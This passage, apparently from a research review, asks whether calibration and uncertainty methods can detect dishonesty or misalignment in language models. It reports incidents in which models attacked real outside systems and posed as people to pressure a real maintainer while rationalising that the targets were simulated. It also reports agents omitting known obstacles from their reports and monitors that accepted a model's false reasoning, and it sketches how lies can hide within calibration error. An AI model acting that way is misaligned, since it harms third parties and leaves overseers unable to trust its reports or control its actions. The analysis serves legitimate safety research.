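3. An honest report must therefore carry the right degree of confidence. A flat "It's open" would mislead a listener who asked about Sunday.
4. To check whether a report is honest, people need to know what the speaker believes and how strongly.

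The weak point is "the right degree" in step 3. It could mean the confidence the speaker has, or the confidence that the speaker's record of right answers justifies. Honesty requires the first, and calibration measures the second. For any group of answers, the two are related like this:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − strength of belief) + (strength of belief − accuracy)

The first bracket is a failure of honesty, and the second is a failure of self-knowledge. Calibration error measures only their sum, so it can't show which one caused a gap, and it can miss both if they cancel out.

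| Strength of belief | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Honest? | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | No | No |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | No | Yes |

The case in the last row could easily happen. A developer who finds that a model's "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time might train it to write "60%" instead. Users would get better-calibrated numbers, but if the training changed only the model's wording, the numbers would no longer match what it believes. Supporters could reply that the training might change the belief as well. It is hard to tell which has happened without a separate measure of belief.

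*Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* similarly distinguishes a model's inherent uncertainty from the uncertainty it reports. People tend to read a hedge such as "I think" as a sign of partial belief, but a model trained on human ratings may use the phrase because raters liked it.

Two papers from 2022 explored the argument through experiments. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who had also created TruthfulQA, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They based the training labels on how often GPT-3 got each type of question right, so in effect they taught it to report its track record. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. They hoped this would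 lay the groundwork for more honest models.

Both teams judged the models' confidence mainly by comparing it with accuracy. They showed that models could learn something about their own reliability, but not that a model's stated confidence matched its belief, or that a model with information about its own limits would report them.

### What models learn about themselves

Later work on calibration focused mostly on improving scores and less on what the models had learned. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) examined this directly by training ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and answered without step-by-step reasoning. The test questions covered topics absent from the training set, so a model trained on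 other branches of medicine might be tested on ophthalmology.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every set of questions. The improvement is too large to dismiss, though the comparison is not quite fair. The untrained models wrote down their confidence as a number, whereas Yax and colleagues used a probe to read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

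They then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something that usually goes with it. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also measured how concentrated the model's answers were:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Entropy measures spread. Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options a 97% probability and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the favored option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

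The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All sets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic result looks like the exception. The arithmetic test topics were new but very similar to the training topics, such as easier or harder versions of the same kind of sum. The medical and scientific test topics were much further from anything in training. Across all 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the model's confidence came to its consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so this was a tendency with many exceptions.

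Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge and track record to third-person knowledge. A student who has failed every chemistry test can predict failing the next one, just as a classmate could, without doubting any particular answer. But that record doesn't help predict the student's history result. Doubt can arise in any subject, but it is missing when the student firmly believes something false. The models learned to use consistency early in training and their track record later, and only the use of consistency carried over to new subjects.

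### What this means for confident errors

If a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers, it will not flag wrong answers that the model gives consistently. For example, on medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newer models, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

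A good calibration score can hide this. Suppose a model answers 700 questions consistently and gets 630 right. If it reports 90% confidence on all 700, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it reports the same confidence for its 70 errors as for its right answers. On a subject with more popular misconceptions, suppose it gets only 490 of 700 consistent answers right. If its confidence still depends on consistency, it will still report 90% and be overconfident by 20 points.

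Other results suggest that models can sometimes judge their answers using more than consistency. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Asking for a confidence rating along with each answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Checking whether three more answers to the same question agreed with the first did much worse, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers, while the other made eight and repeated two of them every time.

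These results are encouraging for stated confidence, but they rest on only 17 errors. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues used an equivalent prompt to ask again for confidence in the same answers, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Rewording the request presumably doesn't change the model's underlying confidence in an answer, so the reported number is partly noise.

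On a more unusual task, models' stated confidence was close to useless for judging their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, the correlation was negative, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88 out of 100. Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

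Models may also lose some of this self-knowledge when they are trained to be assistants. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small models, comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training made calibration significantly worse.

Calibration training gives a model partial self-knowledge, which is best on familiar subjects. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, and larger models that reason before answering might do better. But their explanation doesn't depend much on model size. A model has no direct access to the truth, only to what it learned in training, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Catching that kind of error requires an outside check, such as a search, a calculation or a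 person who knows the subject.

Yax and colleagues' result is a problem for truthfulness, but not necessarily for honesty. If a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently, as assumed in the MASK benchmark, then confidence that follows consistency reports fairly faithfully how strongly the model believes its answer. A model that reports 95% confidence in a misconception it firmly holds is then being honest. The result therefore weakens the claim that an honest model would warn people about its mistakes, but leaves open whether models can report their beliefs.

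### Whether a model that knows will say so

MASK is directly relevant to this step. It compares what a model says under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Ren and colleagues built its roughly 1,500 examples around checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The pressure might come from a request for a press statement that protects an employer. Testers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. The answers count as the model's belief only if they agree, and a statement that contradicts that belief counts as a lie.

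The prompts come in six kinds. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists among them inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood, continuing a draft that contains false claims, and giving users a false account of something the model learned privately from its instructions.

Ten well-known models from early 2025 or before lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. No model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of examples. The rest were evasions, refusals or questions on which the model had no stable belief. Ren and colleagues do not count these as lies, so a model can score well on honesty by being evasive.

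The researchers' most useful check on self-knowledge was to take GPT-4o's replies, remove the pressure to lie, and ask the model whether it had lied. Its answers matched the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time, so in most cases GPT-4o could identify its own false statement when asked. Better knowledge of its own reliability would not have helped, because it wasn't mistaken about the facts.

Some of the examples in MASK seem to measure obedience more than dishonesty. When a prompt asks for a misleading press release, a model that writes one may be doing what it was told, as a human speechwriter might. But this doesn't support the argument from calibration to honesty, because whatever the cause, the model had the right belief and stated another. Ren and colleagues also found that models whose choices between outcomes put a higher value on honest actions lied less often. The relationship was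 moderate, but it fits the view that honesty depends on what a model is disposed to do with its knowledge.

MASK leaves out the part of honesty that calibration researchers care about most. It excludes cases where the model has no stable belief and, by design, avoids prompts that might make a model less certain. It can therefore catch a model that says the opposite of what it believes, but not one that is 60% sure and claims to be 95% sure.

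A graded version would combine the two fields. Suppose a model gives a drug trial a 55% chance of success when asked neutrally, but 90% when writing to investors on behalf of the drug's maker. The 35-point gap is evidence of dishonesty even if nobody knows whether the trial will succeed. Unlike ordinary calibration tests, this test wouldn't need an answer key, which makes it attractive for questions whose answers people can't check. It would need confidence estimates that stay stable when a question is reworded. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that this is still difficult, though the average shifts they found, of 4 to 8 points, are small next to a gap of 35. The test would also fail if the model lied strategically in its neutral answers too.

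### What a report leaves out

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents, relays its main finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. The extra omissions appeared in two tests, and OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them.

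A calibration score would not reveal that an agent has left something out. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise twelve monthly sales files, and the March file is missing. The agent writes a report from the other eleven without mentioning the gap. It makes 20 claims about sales in those months, gives each 95% confidence, and gets 19 right, so its calibration error is zero. The manager still doesn't know that March is missing and may plan next year's stock on the wrong total.

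Calibration error is an average over answers that have a confidence level and can be marked right or wrong. The agent gave no answer about the March file, so the omission doesn't affect the average. MASK would miss the omission for a similar reason, since Ren and colleagues deliberately limited it to false statements.

A supporter might suggest asking the agent how confident it is that it finished the whole task as instructed. This would be a better question, because an honest agent would give a very low number. But an agent that has just left the missing file out of its report may not answer honestly, and a low percentage would not tell the manager which file to look for. It would be more useful for the agent to say "I couldn't find the March file," which requires no probability estimate.

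The remedy in Codex supports the same conclusion. An added instruction can't give a model new information about a missing file. If it makes the model mention the file more often, the model already had the information and only needed stronger prompting to report it.

OpenAI already tests for hallucinations and deception separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in one chapter and deceptive interactions with users in the alignment chapter, which includes tests on coding work and on a broken search tool. A company could do well on hallucinations and badly on deception, so a funder who wants fewer misleading reports from agents should ask for evidence from deception tests.

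### Training honesty directly

Researchers can also train models to report honestly. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate account of what the instructions required and where the answer fell short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the main answer. This gave the model less incentive to hide a shortcut than a single reward for both would have.

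In the sales report example, a confession would be the natural place to mention March. But a model can only confess to faults it recognises. If it misread a column in the April file but is sure it didn't, it will sincerely report that nothing went wrong.

Ren and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the older Llama 2 models. The first added an instruction to be honest before the rest of the prompt, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. The second trained the model so that its internal activity looked more like its activity when told to be honest, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither came close to ending the lies, but the single added sentence helped about as much as the training. Neither method was designed to improve the models' estimates of their own accuracy.

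HonestyBench is an example of calibration research, although its name makes it sound like another rival. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. Their benchmark combines ten public sets of factual questions and has more than 560,000 training examples. A model could get a perfect score on it and still lie to its users about everything else.

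Their training method first teaches a model to predict how consistent its own answers will be, which needs no answer key. It then adjusts these predictions using a small number of questions marked right or wrong. With only 1,000 marked questions, the method achieved about 98% of the performance it reached with all 560,000 marked. It also did better on an unfamiliar exam than training on marked answers alone. Yax and colleagues' findings help explain this, since consistency is the signal that carries over to new subjects. They also suggest that the method will still miss confident errors in those subjects.

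Ni and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and add a small component that outputs a confidence score. This protects the model's other abilities, but the model's answers to users also stay the same. A developer would have to display the score or train the model to express a matching level of confidence.

If 1,000 marked questions are nearly enough to calibrate a small model on factual questions, a large grant to mark more of them is hard to justify. The table shows where calibration training and direct honesty training overlap. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and nobody has yet compared the two in one experiment with equal budgets.

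| Failure | Calibration training | Honesty training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is consistently wrong about an unfamiliar subject | Little help | Little help, since the model believes its answer |
| The model is 60% sure but sounds certain | Helps | Helps, if trainers can measure how sure the model is |
| The model contradicts its belief under pressure | Little help | Helps |
| The model leaves a known obstacle out of its report | Little help | Helps |

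The second row is the only one where the two kinds of training are alternative ways to do the same thing, and in that case honesty training depends on uncertainty methods. To reward a model for honestly reporting that it is 60% sure, trainers need an estimate of its confidence that doesn't come from the statement they are judging. They could get one from a probe or from the model's consistency across repeated answers. If they judged the statement by the accuracy of the model's answers instead, they would be rewarding calibration and might teach the model to report confidence levels it doesn't have.

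### How far honesty depends on calibration

An honest model needs some access to its own degree of belief in order to report it, but that degree of belief doesn't have to match the model's accuracy. A weather forecaster who sincerely says 90% and is right 70% of the time forecasts poorly but isn't being dishonest.

A reasonable objection to this is that most people would call the forecaster dishonest, or at least careless with the truth, if they knew that their "90%" had meant 70% for years and kept saying 90%. People expect an honest speaker to take account of what they know about their own reliability. By that standard, a model that has learned its track record in arithmetic ought to use it, and calibration on familiar subjects becomes part of honesty. The standard can't reasonably extend to subjects where the model has no record to learn from, which are also where Yax and colleagues found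 that its confidence stopped tracking its accuracy.

Calibration therefore makes an honest model much more useful, as supporters claim, because a sincere "90%" is of little use to a doctor if it could mean anything from 50% to 99%. But calibration does not make a model honest. GPT-4o could usually recognise its own lies, and the GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles they knew about. For a funder mainly interested in honesty, the best uncertainty projects measure a model's confidence independently of what it says, then check whether the two still agree when the model has a reason to exaggerate.

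## Does uncertainty work leave deception and misalignment untouched?

Most uncertainty work leaves deception and misalignment untouched. Common uncertainty methods can't tell a lie from a sincere answer, and they don't examine a model's goals. Supporters hope that confidence estimates could still expose lies or stop agents that misjudge their situation. The evidence that they can expose lies is weak so far. Agents did misjudge their situation badly in several incidents in 2026, but replays showed that an agent can also acknowledge possible harm to real people and carry on.

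### The calibrated deceiver

A misaligned model can have well-calibrated beliefs and misreport them when that serves its goal. It can also report them truthfully and still pursue a harmful goal.

A truthful model can be dangerous. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut costs, and the agent optimizes for nothing else. It forecasts a 90% chance that skipping a safety inspection will save money this year, reports this to anyone who asks, and skips the inspection. If 90 of every 100 such forecasts come true, its calibration error is zero. An uncertainty method would find nothing wrong, because the forecasts are sound and the fault lies in the decision to skip the inspection.

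A model that misreports its beliefs does leave a trace in its calibration error, but the trace can be tiny. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions about a company's computer systems. The model answers 995 of them honestly and is perfectly calibrated on those. The other five concern changes that it secretly made. It says with 90% confidence that each change is harmless, although it knows that each one is harmful, so its honest confidence would be 0%. It has misstated its confidence by 90 points on the five questions that matter most:

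added calibration error = (5 ÷ 1,000) × 0.90 = 0.0045

The lies can add at most this much, which is less than half a percentage point. If the model were slightly underconfident in its other answers given with 90% confidence, the lies would cancel some of that error, and the total error could fall.

A closer look at the results wouldn't help much. If the model gave 200 honest answers at 90% confidence, 180 were right. Including the five lies lowers the accuracy from 90% to 87.8% (180 of 205), but chance alone would often move the accuracy of a group this size by two points.

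AUC has the same weakness. If 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and five of those are lies, the lies can lower AUC by at most 0.025, for example from 0.85 to 0.825. Asking more questions doesn't help if the share of lies stays the same, and a model that lies only when it expects nobody to check may not lie in the test. Testers could give more weight to the questions that matter, but they would need to know which ones those are and have the true answers, which would already let them catch the lies.

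### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known method that compares repeated answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, then measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × log(share of answers in the group)

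One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D instead. If it gives the right answer six times out of ten and the wrong one four times, its semantic entropy is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms), a sign to the user that the answer is unreliable. If it gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is 0, whether that answer is right or wrong.

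Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "confabulations", their term for errors that change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. They excluded errors learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They also wrote that the method does not directly address models that are confidently wrong because their training objectives produce dangerous behaviour, or models that systematically mislead users. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

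A strategic lie fits that description. A model that lies by calling its secret changes harmless will probably do so in all ten answers, which gives the lowest possible entropy. If it lied in only half of them, the method would flag the disagreement but couldn't show that dishonesty had caused it.

### Agreement and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this criticism to most of the field. They argue that the mainstream methods for language models cluster outputs and measure how well they agree, not whether they are true. Semantic entropy clusters outputs explicitly. Graph-based methods link answers by similarity and use the links to estimate the number of separate meanings. P(true) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and measures the probability it gives to "True". Chen and colleagues count this as clustering too, because it tests whether the answer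 lies in a region of the model's internal space linked to high confidence, but they acknowledge that it works differently from the others.

They ran one method of each type with Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions, and compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap (the number of questions both methods flagged divided by the number either flagged) ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. If each method flags 100 questions out of 1,000, an overlap of 0.08 means they share about 15, compared with about 10 for two random selections.

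People who relied on different methods would therefore check very different answers. But the result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that all the methods measure the same thing, and it comes from a single model and dataset. It also doesn't show how many confident errors each method missed.

Chen and colleagues' argument about averages is more convincing. A method can reach an AUC of 0.80 by handling the many easy cases well and still give high confidence to a harmful error. They borrow a remedy from privacy research, where an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty counts as a serious breach even if it does no better than guessing on average. They would allow a method to raise false alarms on only about 0.1% of right answers, then count the errors it catches. If a model got 9,000 of 10,000 questions right, the method could raise about nine false alarms while trying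 to flag the 1,000 errors. This is a better test for confident errors, though it would detect the calibrated deceiver only if the questions happened to prompt it to lie.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. The most relevant to deception is that uncertainty is supposed to measure belief. On this view, if a model firmly believes something false, a good method should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the belief. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful in research, but argue that it does little to prevent harm if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. That is a reasonable standard for catching mistakes. To catch lies, though, people need a method that tracks belief regardless of truth, so they can compare the belief with the statement. Semantic entropy doesn't provide this, because it works from the statements themselves.

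Liang and colleagues partly answer the criticism. They trained predictors on several kinds of information from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether a model's answer was correct. For one Qwen model, adding internal states to a predictor that used only the meanings of sampled answers raised its AUC on TriviaQA from 0.871 to 0.908. The gain was similar on another set of factual questions but almost vanished on a multiple-choice exam. On open-ended questions, internal states helped most with confident errors, although every signal weakened as the model's confidence rose.

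This shows that agreement among answers misses some of the information in a model's internals. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who exempt trained predictors from their criticism because these learn from answers marked right or wrong. They also recommend breaking long answers into individual claims and checking each against search engines, databases or proof checkers. These checks would catch lies about checkable facts as well as honest errors, because both are false. They would miss a known obstacle that a model left out of a report, or a true statement that served a harmful plan.

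### Harm from honest mistakes

Supporters can reply that a method can prevent harm without detecting deception. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group behind the method, gives the examples of medical errors and lawyers who rely on invented precedents. A patient who avoids the wrong dose benefits whether or not the method would work against a scheming model.

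This is a good reason to want uncertainty methods, but critics can accept it without changing their minds about deception. They can also add that companies have commercial reasons to reduce many of these mistakes. The reply is more relevant to alignment if honest mistakes also cause behaviour that looks misaligned. For example, an agent might attack a stranger's computer because it mistakenly believes the stranger is part of an exercise. Better estimates of its own uncertainty might prevent the attack.

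### The incidents that Anthropic investigated

Several incidents in 2026 seemed to fit this description. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After examining three of the cases more closely, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

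In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

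Correcting the model's beliefs often failed to change its behaviour, even though the case so far looks like a serious failure of calibration. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whatever evidence it saw. When a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

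One exchange shows why a better probability might not be enough. Asked how likely its target was to be real, the model said 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth one point and harming a real stranger costs *H* points. At a 5% chance that the target is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if:

0.95 × 1 > 0.05 × *H*, or *H* < 19

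At a 1% chance of harm, the model should stop if harming a stranger is more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the model should have stopped at any of these figures, even though its estimates were far too low. Anthropic asked it the same kind of question in other cases where it had acknowledged some chance of harm. It retreated from that acknowledgment in 56% of them and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

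A reminder of which systems were in scope worked better, but the effect faded. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects the model's own recent activity made it more likely to keep going.

In the other two cases, the models' beliefs seem to have mattered more. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model ran its own checks and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet. It stopped after recognising a real company, but backed off in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays of that moment. When researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, it backed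 off every time.

The research model also responded well to an option resembling abstention. Its assigned target had gone offline during the test, so it could no longer finish the task as intended. When Anthropic replayed the test from that point and told the model it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it always did so within four turns. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because tests give no credit for abstaining. An agent that doubts whether it should continue needs both a good estimate of its doubt and an acceptable way to stop.

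### Comparing internal and stated confidence

Uncertainty methods might also help reveal lies. If a model's internal activity indicates a 40% chance that its target is real but its stated estimate is 1%, the gap is a warning sign. MASK doesn't test for this, but Anthropic came closer by examining Mythos 5's internal activity while its output described its surroundings as simulated.

One of the tools measured how closely the model's activity resembled the activity that usually comes before a given word. Signs of hedging words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched comparison, although the text contained no hedging. Another tool translated the activity into short written descriptions. The model referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) a description indicated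 that the environment was real.

These results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The tool that writes the descriptions can produce false ones. The difference in hedging between the two kinds of sentence is also small. If both kinds were equally common and a monitor flagged every hidden hedge as a sign of dishonesty, about 41% of its flags would be on the comparison sentences.

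The research model provides some evidence against the idea. Similar analysis of its original reasoning found no sign that it was withholding doubt or secretly believed its environment was real. At one point, after establishing that its internet access was real, it did seem to rationalise, and kept constructing reasons to continue. Either it was sincere most of the time, or the tools couldn't detect what it was hiding.

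Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. A sincere estimate shouldn't depend on who will read it. Anyone could measure this gap without access to the model's internals, but the effect is modest, and a model that deceived more carefully would give the same answer in both settings.

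None of this can reliably detect lying, because a gap may also come from a bias the model isn't aware of. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. If developers trained a model until the gap disappeared, they couldn't easily tell whether it had become more honest or had learned to hide its uncertainty from the tools.

### The UK incident

A separate incident, at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, is harder to explain as a mistake about what was real. In nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to compromise a software project and posed as other people to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures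 in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They started shortly before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

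With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays, though with that sample size the true rate could be as low as about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, which should have been unnecessary, it continued in only three of 25 replays.

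Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of seven, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly showed the gap, so a single question is an unreliable measure of what a model believes.

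A model might also know that an action is harmful but not think about the harm while it works. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A tool that regularly asked an agent whether its next step could hurt anyone might help. It may not be enough, though, because Mythos 5 rarely stopped when Anthropic's researchers challenged it directly.

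Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged character, although many real programmers use them. Unbiased mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

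Newer Claude models did better in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement this explained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, though in 89% it said that its tool results were fabricated.

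### Mistaken belief or bad motive?

The table compares four explanations for what Mythos 5 did in the two incidents. They can overlap, and the evidence points to a mixture.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It sincerely believed that its targets were simulated | It said so repeatedly, and an outright statement ended its original plan in Anthropic's replays | In the UK replays, 16 clarifications did not lower the attack rate |
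| Its wish to finish the task distorted its beliefs | Its errors favoured continuing, and fresh copies read the same evidence better | Anthropic found no definite cause in its training |
| It gave too little weight to harm | It attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed | It usually obeyed a direct instruction to stop |
| It had a hidden hostile goal | None in Anthropic's assessment | It kept to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide its actions |

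The two sets of replays differ on whether clear evidence stops the model, possibly because of when the model saw that evidence. In Anthropic's replays, the outright statement came immediately before the model's next move. In the UK replays, the model read the clarifications in a summary at the start and could then act for many turns. If a correction influences the model less as it works, an accurate estimate at the beginning of a task may have little effect by the end.

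Uncertainty methods could help with sincere mistakes, such as Opus 4.7's assumption about what the exercise covered. They could help less when a model distorts its beliefs to finish its task, because the same pressure may distort its confidence. If a model expects harm and goes ahead anyway, it needs training or controls that change its behaviour. The incidents therefore support much of the critics' objection, even though nobody found a scheming model.

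### Monitors that believe the model

The incidents also give a better reason to fund uncertainty work: a model's false confidence can spread to the system monitoring it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so they found no real harm. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviours reliably.

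A monitor could instead judge for itself whether the targets were real, and report how sure it was. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 that recognised 79% of the evidence suggest that this is feasible even if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, as long as it doesn't read the agent's account first. But the 79% figure doesn't show how often such a monitor would mistake a genuine simulation for the real world. Suppose ten of 1,000 test runs reach real systems, and the monitor flags 79% of those and 20% of the rest. It would raise about 206 alarms, of which about eight would be correct. Reviewers would have to investigate about 26 alarms to find each real incident, and might soon start to ignore them.

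## Which alignment proposals depend on uncertainty estimates, and are the estimates good enough?

At least four alignment proposals depend on good uncertainty estimates, and the estimates are not yet good enough for any of these proposals to serve as a main safeguard. The proposals are cautious reward models, a guardrail called Scientist AI, estimates of very rare misbehaviour, and error rates for the tests and judges that assess other models. Estimating these error rates is the most tractable, because much of the work needs only ordinary statistics and carefully labelled examples.

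### Reward models that penalise disagreement

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. But the reward model mistakenly gives some bad answers high scores, and the chatbot can learn to produce those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A cautious version uses several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a warning:

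cautious score = average score − *k* × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and *k* sets the degree of caution. With *k* = 1, an answer with an average score of 8 and a spread of 3 gets an adjusted score of 5, so it ranks below an answer with an average of 7 and a spread of 0.5, which gets 6.5. The method assumes that the models' scores differ most on the answers they score inaccurately.

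Early tests of that assumption were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs of text summaries people should compare. The models were trained on human verdicts for 4,096 of about 93,000 pairs. Choosing pairs on which the models disagreed did not produce a better reward model than choosing at random. In a second experiment, where the researchers knew the correct probabilities, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Disagreement was a poor guide to error even though the models' combined predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

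*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in later training. But some reward hacking remained with both kinds, because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors.

### Results from 2026

Recent work has clarified when a penalty should help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for the cautious score:

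cautious score = −β × log(average of *e*^(−score/β))

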